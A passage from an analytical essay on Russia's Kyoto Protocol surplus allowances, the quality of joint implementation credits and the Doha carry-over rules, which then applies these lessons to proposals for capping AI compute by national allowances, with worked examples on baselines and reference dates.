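| Ukraine | 0% from 1990 | none known | April 2004 |
| Russia | 0% from 1990 | EU support for WTO entry | November 2004 |
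| Australia | +8% from 1990, with land clearing in the baseline | none known | December 2007 |

Poland had a lenient target, but it ratified to join the EU. Its environment minister, Stanisław Żelichowski, said in 2002 that ratification could bring "essential political benefits" for European integration. Polish officials also worried that Poland would be unable to sell its surplus once it joined the EU, because members could pool and redistribute their targets. Poland ratified anyway, which suggests that income from allowances was not its main reason.

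In 2005 the European Commission made Poland cut its planned allowances for companies in the EU's own emissions market by 16.5%, or 141 million tonnes, for 2005 to 2007. The cut did not take away Poland's Kyoto allowances for 2008 to 2012, so McLean and Stone overstate what happened when they write that the EU later compelled Poland to surrender its surplus.

Ukraine is the closest comparison with Russia. It had the same target and a surplus with the same origin. Sabonis-Helf, who compared climate policy in Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, writes that all three stood to benefit from Kyoto's mechanisms. Unlike Russia, Ukraine had no leverage, because its emissions did not count towards the 55% threshold. It ratified seven months before Russia, and a month before the EU and Russia reached their trade deal.

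Ukraine's ratification in April 2004 suggests that a surplus could be enough for a state that had no veto, and that Russia delayed because of its veto rather than because the surplus was too small. But Ukraine ratified almost two years after the EU, so the prospect of selling allowances did little to speed up its decision. Ratifying also committed Ukraine to little at the time, since its target would bind it only if Russia joined. There is little direct evidence of the Ukrainian government's motives, which may have included pleasing the EU.

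Australia shows that a lenient target may not be enough to get a state to ratify. According to Wickwire, Australia initially estimated that its emissions would rise by 18% and agreed to the protocol when the other states accepted a rise of 8%. A clause in Article 3 also let states whose land use and forests were a net source of emissions in 1990 count land clearing in their baseline. This raised Australia's limit, and because Australia had cleared much less land since then, it needed no new policy to benefit. Like Russia, it gained from a baseline year with unusually high emissions.

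McLean and Stone nevertheless expected the target to cost Australia something. Australia had a surplus relative to its 1997 emissions, but its CO2 emissions kept growing, and they predicted that it would eventually have to cut them. Their calculation leaves out land clearing, so it probably overstates the cost. John Howard's conservative government maintained that Australia would meet the target but still refused to ratify, objecting that the United States and the large developing countries had no binding limits.

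Other countries had little reason to offer Australia a side payment, because its ratification could not replace Russia's and was not needed once Russia had joined. Australia ratified in December 2007, within weeks of Kevin Rudd's Labor Party winning an election, and accepted the same target that Howard had refused.

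## What happened to the surplus after the treaty took effect?

Russia is not known to have sold any of its surplus allowances directly. It converted about 5% of them into joint implementation credits, mostly in 2012 as prices collapsed, and could do nothing with the rest after it refused a second Kyoto target. The states with Kyoto limits emitted far less than those limits allowed, largely because of the economic collapse that had produced the surplus.

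### Where the allowances went

The table compares the two states with the largest surpluses. The credit counts come from *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015), a study for the Stockholm Environment Institute. Ukraine's surplus and direct sales come from *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014), a report by the French research group CDC Climat.

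| | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus AAUs, 2008–2012 | 5.43 billion | 2.61 billion |
| Sold directly | none known | about 0.05 billion |
| Converted into joint implementation credits | 0.27 billion | 0.50 billion |
| Left over | 5.16 billion (95%) | 2.06 billion (79%) |

Russia's 266 million credits account for all of the roughly 260 million AAUs that had left its registry by 2017, which rules out a large direct sale. Kyoto's rules would have allowed Russia to sell about 5 billion units, based on the required reserve of 11.49 billion that the Russian Federation (2015) reported at the end of the period.

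Hardly anyone needed the surplus allowances, known as assigned amount units (AAUs). Point Carbon's *Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* (2012) put the combined surplus of all states at 13.1 billion units. Apart from Canada, which was leaving the treaty, the states still short of units needed only 11.5 million. The EU's emissions market, the largest carbon market, did not accept AAUs at all.

Russia had also done little to attract the governments that were buying. *Russia and Japan* (Korppoo and Ikeda, 2006) found that Japan had developed no Kyoto cooperation with Russia, mainly because Russia was not ready to use the treaty's mechanisms. Japan eventually bought 226 million AAUs, many of them from the Czech Republic, Ukraine and Estonia. Point Carbon attributed Russia's absence from the market to domestic politics.

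### Green investment schemes

The states that sold AAUs had to offer a green investment scheme, in which the seller promises to spend the revenue on cutting emissions or on other environmental projects. Russia helped develop the idea during the talks that ended at Marrakesh in 2001, but never sold allowances under it. Estonia sold 72.6 million AAUs this way for €388 million and supported projects such as better district heating and public transport.

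By September 2012, sellers had agreed to 56 deals covering 314 million AAUs, and every known deal used such a scheme. The newer EU members made about 85% of the sales. Kollmuss and colleagues put the final total at about 450 million AAUs, less than 4% of the surplus.

The treaty did not require a green investment scheme. A government could legally meet its target with surplus allowances created by an economic collapse, but it would be spending public money on a purchase that did nothing for the climate. Kollmuss and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that this made some governments hesitate to buy from states with large surpluses. According to Point Carbon, European buyers considered the environmental spending vitally important.

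The schemes only partly solved the problem, because each contract set its own terms. Some sellers paid for cuts they could measure, while others put the money into general programmes. Even a properly run scheme might cut emissions by much less than a tonne for each allowance sold. If an allowance sells for €10 and insulating buildings costs €50 per tonne of emissions avoided, the sale pays for a cut of a fifth of a tonne but lets the buyer emit a full tonne.

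Falling prices made this worse. AAUs sold for about €14 each in the first deals in autumn 2008, around €10 in 2009, €6 in late 2011 and less than €2 by mid-2012. Some sellers then said the revenue was almost too low to pay for any credible environmental programme, and a few refused to sell.

### Russia's late rush into credits

Joint implementation gave Russia a better way to sell its surplus, because European companies could use the credits in the EU scheme. But Russia was slow to use it, and its first rules, from 2007, never worked in practice. The government replaced them in 2009 and approved its first projects in 2010, when the commitment period was half over.

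The government appointed the state-owned bank Sberbank to run tenders and rate the projects. Sberbank also charged fees and had to approve each sales contract. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that the Danish Energy Agency withdrew from all its Russian projects, citing the bank's part in contract negotiations. The chemical company Halopolymer broke a contract to sell credits at €9 each, saying that Sberbank had recommended €10.

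Russia issued 210 million of its 266 million credits in 2012. The market price of such credits fell from more than €12 in 2010 to less than €0.10 in early 2013, partly because Russia and Ukraine issued so many. In February 2012 a Sberbank director told The Moscow Times (2012) that he expected about 100 million Russian credits to reach the market that year, and spoke of €0.5 billion in proceeds, or about €5 per credit. At that price all of Russia's credits would have earned €1.3 billion, an average of €0.27 billion a year. This is near the bottom of the range Cambridge Economic Policy Associates forecast in 2004. Companies that sold late probably received much less than €5 per credit.

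Korppoo and Gassan-Zade (2014), in *Lessons from JI and GIS for post-2012 carbon finance mechanisms*, call Kyoto's mechanisms the main incentive for Russia and Ukraine to take part, whereas Henry and Sundstrom think Putin cared more about foreign policy and image. Russia's conduct after ratification fits Henry and Sundstrom's view better, because a government that had joined chiefly for the money would hardly have waited more than five years to approve a project. Ukraine, which had its first rules in place by 2006, behaved much more like a state that wanted to sell.

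### Did the credits represent real cuts?

Credits were meant to reward additional projects, meaning those that would not have happened without the income from credits. The host state gave up one AAU for each credit, which was supposed to protect the treaty against bad projects.

Suppose a state has 100 allowances, emits 100 tonnes and issues 10 credits for a project that cuts nothing. It now has 90 allowances and must cut 10 tonnes in some other way, which offsets the 10 extra tonnes the buyer may emit. If the state had started with 150 allowances, it would still have 140 after issuing the credits and would not have to cut anything, so world emissions could rise by 10 tonnes.

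About 95% of all joint implementation credits came from states with large surpluses. Under the treaty's "Track 1", these states could approve projects without UN oversight, and 97% of credits came through that route. Project owners chose and paid their own auditors.

To find out how many projects were additional, Kollmuss and colleagues drew a random sample of 60 from the 642 on record, balanced by host country, project type and track. They read the design documents, plus audit reports and approval letters where they could get them, and judged whether each project's claim to be additional was plausible, questionable or not plausible. They were suspicious of projects built years before the company sought credits, since the credits could hardly have prompted the investment. Because Russia started late, they treated a Russian project as suspect on these grounds only if it claimed credits for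 more than four past years.

The claims were not plausible for 43% of the projects, but these were mostly large ones and produced 73% of the credits in the sample. Another 12% of the credits came from projects with questionable claims. The study also examined the six largest types of project. Three of them show what went wrong:

- Russian oil companies earned credits for using gas that they would otherwise have burned off at the wells. Most of these projects, with almost 80% of the credits of this type, had started six to nine years before their audit.
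- Ukrainian companies earned a quarter of all credits worldwide by removing coal from waste heaps that might catch fire. Their claims implied that the heaps had supplied about 30% of all the coal produced in Ukraine.
- Chemical plants, mainly in Russia, earned credits for destroying powerful greenhouse gases in their waste. These projects probably were additional, but in 2011 two of them dropped the safeguards that had stopped plants from profiting by producing more waste gas. Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* covers a companion study of such plants by the same researchers.

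From these results, Kollmuss and colleagues estimated that joint implementation may have let world emissions rise by about 600 million tonnes. The arithmetic is roughly

872 million credits × 73% not additional × 95% from surplus states ≈ 605 million tonnes

The figure is uncertain because it depends on the researchers' judgement of 60 projects. If all the questionable credits were worthless too, the total would be about 700 million tonnes. But companies in the EU scheme used more than 560 million of the credits, and that market already had too many allowances. Point Carbon pointed out that a company that used a credit could save one of its EU allowances for later. Some of the extra emissions would therefore have come after 2012, or not at all if the EU tightened its market.

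A surplus did not always lead to bad credits. Poland had a large surplus, but the study rated 70% of its credits as coming from high-quality project types, compared with less than 20% for Russia and Ukraine. Polish projects could not overlap with the EU's emissions market, which ruled out many of the types that did badly elsewhere. The surplus removed Russia's and Ukraine's reason to check projects carefully, and Track 1 did not require anyone else to check them.

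### Did states meet their targets?

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that only nine of the 36 states that participated fully emitted more than their targets allowed. Those nine covered the difference with allowances and credits, so all 36 complied. Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol* (2015) reports a technical exception in which Ukraine, then at war, missed the deadline for handing over enough units, although it held more than it needed.

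The earlier report by Morel and Shishlov breaks the result down by group. Its figures include forests and land use as Kyoto counted them.

| Group | Target, relative to base year | Emissions in 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| EU (15 members) | −8.1% | −13.2% |
| Japan | −6.0% | −2.5% |
| All participants except formerly communist states | −6.1% | −9.2% |
| Formerly communist states | −1.9% | −40.6% |
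| All 36 participants | −4.1% | −24.3% |
| United States and Canada (outside the treaty) | −6.9% | +10.3% |

The 24% cut is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. The formerly communist states' annual emissions had already fallen by 2.2 billion tonnes between their base years and 1997, before Kyoto set any limits. That fall equals 18.5% of the whole group's base-year emissions. Shishlov and colleagues calculate that the group beat its combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, so the early fall accounts for nearly all of the margin.

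The other participants cut their emissions, and as a group they would have met their targets without any post-Soviet allowances. Morel and Shishlov attribute this to cleaner energy, the growth of services, less-polluting industry and a shift of production abroad. The financial crisis also reduced developed countries' emissions by 1.5 billion tonnes a year between 2007 and 2009. Morel and Shishlov did not estimate how much of the cut came from climate policy.

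### The fight over carry-over

The unsold allowances became a larger problem as 2012 approached, because the Protocol let states carry them into the next period without limit. Vieweg, Schaeffer and colleagues (2012), in *Political implications of the long-term effect of surplus*, warned that states with a second target might then face no pressure to change course until 2026. Point Carbon expected the targets for 2013 to 2020 and the project credits that states would use to together exceed emissions by 3.6 billion tonnes, even without the old allowances.

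The Dutch environment agency had looked for a compromise before the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009. Its report, *Too hot to handle?* (den Elzen, Roelfsema and Slingerland, 2009), modelled the effects different rules would have by 2020. The table assumes that states made the most ambitious cuts they had offered, except where an option changes their targets.

| Rule for surplus allowances | Cut by industrialised states from 1990 | Carbon price per tonne | Net revenue of Russia and Ukraine |
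|---|---|---|---|
| Carry over everything | 13% | $5 | $11 billion |
| Cancel all surplus, old and new | 21% | $24 | $12 billion |
| Stricter targets for everyone, which use up the old surplus | 25% | $25 | $25 billion |
| Stricter target for Russia, with a reserve it cannot sell | 22% | $24 | $12 billion |
| Limit sales to the amount that earns Russia most | 19% | $15 | $19 billion |

The last three rows list the compromises. Stricter targets for everyone would have cut emissions most, but no government was offering them. The reserve would have protected Russia if its economy grew faster than expected, but Russia would have had to accept a tighter target and give up its old surplus. The final option relied on holding back allowances, which Bernard and colleagues had modelled in 2003.

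By these figures, unrestricted carry-over was the worst outcome for Russia and Ukraine as well as for the climate. They would have earned slightly more if other states had cancelled every surplus allowance, because the higher price would have made it worthwhile to cut emissions and sell the reductions. But den Elzen and colleagues doubted that the talks could end with cancellation imposed on Russia, which might leave the treaty in response. They still recommended pursuing cancellation for strategic purposes in the negotiations. Russia also had non-financial reasons for its attachment to the surplus. A 2009 briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) linked its position to the hardship of the 1990s, which had left a sense that Russia was entitled to recover and grow.

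Copenhagen left the carry-over of surplus allowances unresolved, and in 2012 developing countries proposed much tighter rules. The African Group's *Carry-over of Surplus AAUs* (2012) argued that carry-over should reward states that had done more than they promised, and that helping former communist economies was a separate aim. Under its proposal, only states that took a second target below their 2008 emissions could have used the old surplus. In worked examples published by the UNFCCC (2012), a proposal from the small island states left at most 180 million of 13.2 billion surplus units usable.

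The EU found it hard to take a position because its eastern members held large surpluses. Climate Action Network's *Carry over of surplus Kyoto Assigned Amount Units (AAUs)* (2012) urged the EU to settle its internal differences and join the developing countries.

The conference in Doha that December agreed on a compromise:

- A state with a second target could carry over all its surplus AAUs, but only into a separate reserve.
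- It could use the reserve only if its emissions exceeded its second target.
- It could buy units from other states' reserves only up to 2% of its own first-period allowances. The EU, Japan and several other states also promised not to buy any.
- If its second target was looser than its average emissions in 2008 to 2010, it had to cancel the difference.
- A state without a second target could not sell its old surplus to states that had one.

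The combination was strict for Ukraine, which had offered a target of 76% of its 1990 emissions but was emitting only about 42%. The rules would cancel the new allowances between those two levels, about 310 million a year. Ukraine could not replace them from its old surplus, because it could use that only if its emissions rose above 76%. If its economy recovered, it would have to buy allowances from abroad while holding 2 billion of its own. It could avoid this by accepting a target of 42%, which would let it use the old surplus.

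Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia objected to the new rules, although Russia had no target for the treaty's second period. The conference president, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah of Qatar, declared the package adopted anyway. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan said that the rules, and their adoption over these objections, put their participation in doubt. In June 2013 Russia, Ukraine and Belarus retaliated by blocking the agenda of one of the convention's two permanent negotiating bodies throughout a two-week session in Bonn, demanding a debate on how the conferences take decisions.

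### Why Russia refused a second target

Russia declined a second Kyoto target while it still had 95% of its surplus. In 2001, Victor and colleagues had predicted that Russia would leave the treaty once the surplus ran out and it had to pay to comply.

The forecast was right that Russia would stay only as long as the treaty placed no burden on it or offered it some benefit, but wrong about what would change. The allowances lost their value long before growth could use them up, because there were too many allowances and too few buyers. By 2011, when Russia gave notice, the EU's support for its WTO entry was no longer an inducement either.

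Russia refused a second target a year before the Doha rules, so the rules cannot have caused the refusal. Russia may have anticipated them, though, because governments had been discussing cancellation since at least 2009. Japan and New Zealand also declined second targets, and Russia and Japan both complained that Kyoto did not bind the largest emitters.

Once the rules were known, Russia had even less reason to reconsider. A second target would have given it no new surplus to sell, and it could have used its old surplus only if its emissions exceeded that target. By staying out, Russia gave up joint implementation after 2012, but credits from those projects were almost worthless by then.

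### A target still measured from 1990

Russia has kept 1990 as its baseline ever since. A 2013 presidential decree limited 2020 emissions to 75% of the 1990 level. Russia first set its 2030 limit at 70–75%, then at 70% in its 2020 climate plan. In its 2025 plan under the Paris Agreement, Kyoto's successor, it set a limit of 65–67% for 2035 and described it as more ambitious than the previous limit.

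Russia's emissions averaged 67% of the Kyoto baseline from 2008 to 2012, without subtracting the carbon its forests absorbed. The 2035 limit is therefore no lower than the level Russia reached about 25 years earlier, and it is easier to meet because Russia now subtracts that carbon.

In the plan, Russia expects its net emissions between 1990 and 2035 to total 66.6 billion tonnes less than if they had stayed at the 1990 level, an average cut of about 1.5 billion tonnes a year. The cut promised for 2035 is smaller, at most 1.2 billion tonnes even when measured from the Kyoto baseline of 3.32 billion. The 2035 limit is therefore loose, since emissions must have been well below it for much of the period.

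The same total implies that Russia's net emissions averaged roughly half their 1990 level from 1991 to 2023, assuming, as the plan does, that emissions follow a straight path from 2023 to the 2030 and 2035 limits. If emissions are still near that average, the 2035 limit would let them rise by about a third.

A loose target does less direct harm under the Paris Agreement than under Kyoto, because Russia does not receive tradable allowances for the difference between its target and its emissions. But states can still trade credits from projects. Kollmuss and colleagues warned before the Paris conference that a state with a target above its expected emissions would again have no reason to check whether its credits represented real cuts.

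### What the concession cost and what it gained

The surplus did much less damage than its size suggested. Only 266 million of Russia's 5.43 billion surplus allowances reached other states, as credits. Even if every credit represented no real cut in emissions and let a buyer emit an extra tonne, the credits would have added 266 million tonnes, about six weeks of Russia's own emissions. Russia's proportional share of the Stockholm estimate is lower, at about 185 million tonnes.

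This was partly luck, because the American withdrawal that made Russia's ratification indispensable also removed the largest potential buyer. Shishlov and colleagues calculate that if the United States and Canada had taken part, the group's margin below its target would have been about 1 billion tonnes a year smaller. Surplus allowances from Russia and its neighbours could have covered that shortfall without anyone cutting emissions.

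Bringing the treaty into force also did harm outside Russia, because it let Ukraine and other countries issue credits. The full 600 million tonnes should therefore count among the harms of bringing it into force. The flood of poor credits also hurt some better projects by contributing to the price crash. Market participants told Kollmuss and colleagues that some Ukrainian projects to capture landfill gas and cut industrial emissions were no longer viable after the crash.

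The gains are harder to measure. The EU's 15 older members emitted about 2.8 billion tonnes less over the five years than they would have at their base-year level. Kyoto's entry into force made up for the 600 million tonnes if it caused a little over a fifth of that cut, but it may have caused less. The EU approved its emissions market in 2003, before anyone knew whether Russia would ratify, and Morel and Shishlov consider the causal link between Kyoto and that market unclear. The treaty also couldn't stop a state from leaving, and Canada withdrew without penalty.

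The treaty's entry into force gave the clean development mechanism a firm legal basis. Its projects in developing countries attracted more than $200 billion of investment, but the scheme was not designed to lower total emissions, because each credit let its buyer emit an extra tonne. Morel and Shishlov counted the common system for reporting and checking emissions among Kyoto's main successes, and recommended that the Paris negotiators extend it to more countries. The concession to Russia probably added little to emissions, but there is no firm evidence that the treaty it helped to save cut them by much more than that.

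## Who would gain from compute allowances based on past use?

Allowances based on past use would favour any state whose use of AI computing power had fallen since the reference year, or had grown more slowly than that of other states. Almost every other state would face a deep cut, because computing power is growing fast. Most published proposals avoid the problem by limiting the size of each training run, so there is no total to divide between states.

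### Limits on runs and limits on totals

Some researchers want international limits on AI computing power ("compute") because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and compute is the easiest input to AI to control. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Semafor reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to pause frontier research while the industry prepares to develop AI safely.

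A limit on compute can take two main forms. A per-run threshold bans any training run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). An allowance gives each state or company a share of a fixed total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four set a strict per-run threshold, and their lead authors are Aaron Scher, Ananthi Al Ramiah, Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre. The other four deal mainly with verification and leave the size of the limit open.

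| Proposal (2025) | Ban on training runs above | Licences or monitoring above | Ban on processing speed above | Cap on chip production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none | yes |
| Al Ramiah | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | yes |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | no |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | no |

The strictest threshold is a thousand times lower than the loosest. The speed limits restrict how many chips can work together. Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a standard unit, performs about 10^15 operations per second, so Miotti's limit corresponds to about 10,000 H100s and Aguirre's to about 100,000. At Aguirre's maximum speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take just under four months.

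A per-run threshold is the same for every developer, so it involves no allowances based on past use. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would still stop a company that regularly trains larger models from doing so, while it would not affect one that has never come near that size. But the smaller company would get no allowance to sell for the difference, so a threshold cannot create a surplus like Russia's.

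Thresholds also leave total computing unlimited. A developer could do a thousand runs of 10^24 FLOP and use as much compute as one run of 10^27. Governments that wanted to limit the total would need some way to divide it. The chip production caps in the Scher and Al Ramiah proposals would also require someone to decide who gets the chips that factories may still make. Koopmanschap and Barten list no national allowances among the policies in the eight proposals, though they were cataloguing ways to enforce an agreement and might not have recorded a rule for sharing compute.

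### Proposals that divide a total

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, limits national totals. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), participating countries would cap their production of robots and compute, auction permits, and distribute the revenue to their citizens. Companies could then trade the permits. In the scenario, the caps let production grow fourfold each year, and the American cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents.

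An auction decides which companies get permits within a country, but governments would still have to agree on each country's cap. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious cap that China and the United States would both accept. The United States would object to caps based on how many robots each country already has, while a limit per person would reduce China's lead.

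The positions would probably be reversed for compute, where the United States leads. It would gain from caps based on current numbers, and China would gain from a limit per person. Plan A covers both robots and compute, so applying the same rule to both would give each country something it wanted and something it disliked.

There appears to be no published proposal to divide compute between states in proportion to their past use. The closest is a scheme for companies that Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose in *AI Cap-and-Trade* to make AI more efficient, reduce emissions from data centres and help small companies compete. The allowances would cover only inference (running finished models for users), because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all computing would harm research. Training, which most worries supporters of international limits, would remain uncapped.

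Companies above a certain size would receive their allowances free, since Bornstein and Bedi fear that they would otherwise move abroad. The paper describes two ways to set the amounts. Grandfathering gives each company a fraction of its past use:

allowances = γ × past use

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls over time. Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

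Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the electrical power it may use for each one. The assistance factor lets the government give more allowances to a company that uses clean energy, for example, or fewer to one that has broken the rules.

Suppose two companies each perform 100 operations, one using 1 unit of power per operation and the other using 2. Grandfathering at 90% of past use would give them 90 and 180 units, so the wasteful company would get twice as much. A benchmark of 1.35 units per operation, which is 90% of their average, would give each of them 135 units. The efficient company could then sell 35 units, while the wasteful one would have to buy 65 or compute less.

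Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would perform fewer operations under their scheme, but the proof assumes each company's allowance is fixed, while in their formula the allowance rises with output. Each extra operation would use 1 unit of the efficient company's allowance and, once the government updated its output figure, raise that allowance by 1.35 units, so the company would have a reason to compute more. Benchmarking avoids rewarding past waste, but it rewards current use, which a company can still change.

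Governments have already set national quotas for chips, though only through export controls. Under an American rule of January 2026, total shipments of each type of chip to China could not exceed half the number that buyers had acquired for use in the United States. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that this would allow China up to 850,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips (CNAS 2026). CNAS assumed that 85% of the roughly 2 million H200s Nvidia had sold went to American customers.

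The Biden administration's earlier system did not use past purchases in this way. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three groups of countries, one with almost free access to advanced chips, one under strict caps and one with no access. The United States has since rescinded that system. In both cases one state imposed quotas on others without limiting itself, whereas an international agreement would have to set an American allowance too.

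### Who has the compute now?

The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. The most recent national estimates, from October 2026, are in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The group used customs records to trace where chips ended up and added the chips China makes itself.

| What the estimate measures | Period | United States | China | Others |
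|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power by destination of chips | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Computing power by owner of chips | end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% | at most 24% |
| Performance of known chip clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |

The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the October estimates, puts the United States' share of new computing power in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of computing power is lower because it relies more heavily on weaker chips.

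The ownership figure for China comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The American figure in that row counts only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, so the true share is higher. Epoch AI's cluster data depend on finding and confirming individual sites. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used similar data, warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

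Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about China's total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries, which counts as Chinese if it is measured by who uses it but not by where it is located.

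The American lead over China in compute is 5 to 1 among known clusters, about 7 to 1 by destination and roughly 14 to 1 by owner. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts it at roughly 10 to 1. These figures are for different dates, so some of the variation reflects real change. But China's allowance could still be three times as large under one measure as under another, and the choice of reference year would also be open to dispute.

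### A worked example

In this illustrative example, three states, A, B and C, use 75, 15 and 10 units of compute in the reference year, and their use doubles every year. Two years later they agree to return to the reference level.

| | State A | State B | State C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in the reference year, which becomes the allowance | 75 | 15 | 10 | 100 |
| Use two years later | 300 | 60 | 40 | 400 |
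| Cut needed | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Use two years later if export controls restrict B | 300 | 12 | 40 | 352 |
| Cut needed in that case | 75% | none (surplus of 3) | 75% | |

Without export controls, every state has to give up three-quarters of its compute. Russia was in the opposite position under Kyoto, because its emissions had fallen by a third since the baseline year. If use multiplies by g each year and the reference year is t years old, the cut is

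1 − 1/g^t

Recent growth has been faster than a doubling every year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, returning to the level of two years earlier would require a cut of 85%, and even returning to the level of six months earlier would require a cut of 38%.

The last two rows show the case where export controls reduce B's use from 15 to 12. B then has 3 more allowances than it needs and, like Russia, did nothing to earn them. It holds 15% of the allowances but accounts for only 3.4% of current use.

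B would find buyers far more easily than Russia did. A and C would be 255 units short between them, so they would compete for B's 3 surplus units. If B sold them, the three states would use 100 units in total instead of 97. The sale would weaken the limit only slightly, but each unit could be very expensive. If A had imposed the export controls, it would be paying B for allowances that B had left over because of those controls.

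An outright surplus of this kind is unlikely while compute grows so fast. Epoch AI finds that China's share by ownership has fallen, but the amount it owns may still have grown. If the world total grows 2.6 times in a year and a state's share halves, the state still has 30% more compute than before. Export controls can stop new chips, but they do not remove those already installed. A state's use could fall suddenly if it depended on computing power rented abroad and lost access to it.

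A state can also gain without having a surplus. If B's use had doubled from 15 to 30 over the two years, B would have to cut by 50%, while A and C would have to cut by 75%. An old reference year therefore favours states whose use has grown slowly since then, whether because of export controls, a weak economy or a lack of interest in AI.

Any surplus that a state saved would also become more useful over time, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same compute. A tonne of CO2, by contrast, does much the same damage whenever someone emits it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much compute past improvements in algorithms had required and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments would have to keep lowering a per-run threshold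 as algorithms improve. Governments would have to shrink allowances too, including saved ones.

### Choosing a baseline

States could share out the same total in other ways. The next table divides 100 units between the three states, using the version of the example where export controls have reduced B's use to 12 units. It assumes that B's chips are half as powerful as the others', and that A has 5% of the three states' population, B has 20% and C has 75%. Projected use is each state's forecast for the following year. A and C expect their use to double again, while B forecasts 120 units, the amount it would have reached without export controls.

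| Basis for sharing | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Current use | 85 | 3 | 11 |
| Number of installed chips | 82 | 7 | 11 |
| Projected use | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Population | 5 | 20 | 75 |
| Current use, for comparison | 300 | 12 | 40 |

Allowances based on current use give B the least, because they make the effect of the export controls permanent. Every state would have to cut by 72%, so nobody would have a surplus. Counting chips doubles B's allowance, since a weak chip counts for as much as a strong one. This could matter in practice, because China has 18% of chips but only 10% of computing power.

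Basing allowances on projected use gives the same result here as basing them on past use, but only because everyone accepts B's forecast. Russia's shifting emission forecasts in the 1990s suggest that they should not accept it, because a state has a reason to forecast high. Forecasts of compute would be even harder to check, because they would depend on how long export controls lasted and how quickly chips improved.

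Allocating allowances by population produces the largest surpluses. C would receive 75 units while using 40, and B would have 8 left over. A would receive 5 units, 98% less than it uses now, so it would have to buy allowances for almost all the compute it ran. This rule would compensate countries that have never had much compute, but it would also transfer a great deal of money from the United States to countries with many people and few chips.

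Installed chips may be the easiest basis to check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. Together these are 83% of the total. Past use is harder to establish, because two companies with the same chips may have used them for very different amounts of time.

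A chip-based allowance would also give states a reason to declare their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding hidden chips the hardest part of enforcement. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to conceal it, but the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. But under a tight cap, the reward for declaring chips would be small. In the example, a state could keep just over a quarter of its use for an average declared chip, but could run a hidden one all the time.

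### The reference date

If the reference date is in the future, states have a reason to build up their compute before then. In the version of the example without export controls, A, B and C use 300, 60 and 40 units. Suppose they agree to divide 100 allowances according to next year's use. If B then uses 90 units instead of the planned 60 and the others keep to their plans, B's allocation rises from 15 to about 21, and A and C receive fewer allowances.

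The other states would probably raise their use too. If all three raised it by half, each would get the same allocation as before, but their combined compute would be 50% higher before any cuts began. Reaching 100 units would then require a cut of 83% instead of 75%. If the agreement instead gave each state a fixed fraction of its own use, the build-up would raise the total from 100 allowances to 150.

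Buying chips to win allowances would be difficult to police. Capacity more than doubles each year anyway, so nobody can easily tell whether a state is buying chips for that reason or because it wants to use them.

Kyoto's joint implementation scheme created the same incentive, though it used project credits and had no future reference date. The two chemical plants that dropped their safeguards in 2011 could earn more credits by producing more waste gas, because the credits depended on production they still controlled.

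A reference date in the past removes this incentive, because states can't increase their past use. By the 1997 Kyoto meeting, no state could increase its 1990 emissions, but it could still revise its estimate of them, as Russia later did twice. Past compute may be easier to check than past emissions, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Customs and sales records held outside a state could show roughly how many chips it had received by a given date.

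The drawback of using a past date is that it requires large cuts. Governments could make the cuts smaller by using the past date only to set each state's share and choosing a larger total. In the example with export controls, a total of 200 would give A 150 units, B 30 and C 20, so A and C would have to cut by 50% instead of 75%. But B still uses only 12 units, so its surplus would grow from 3 to 18.

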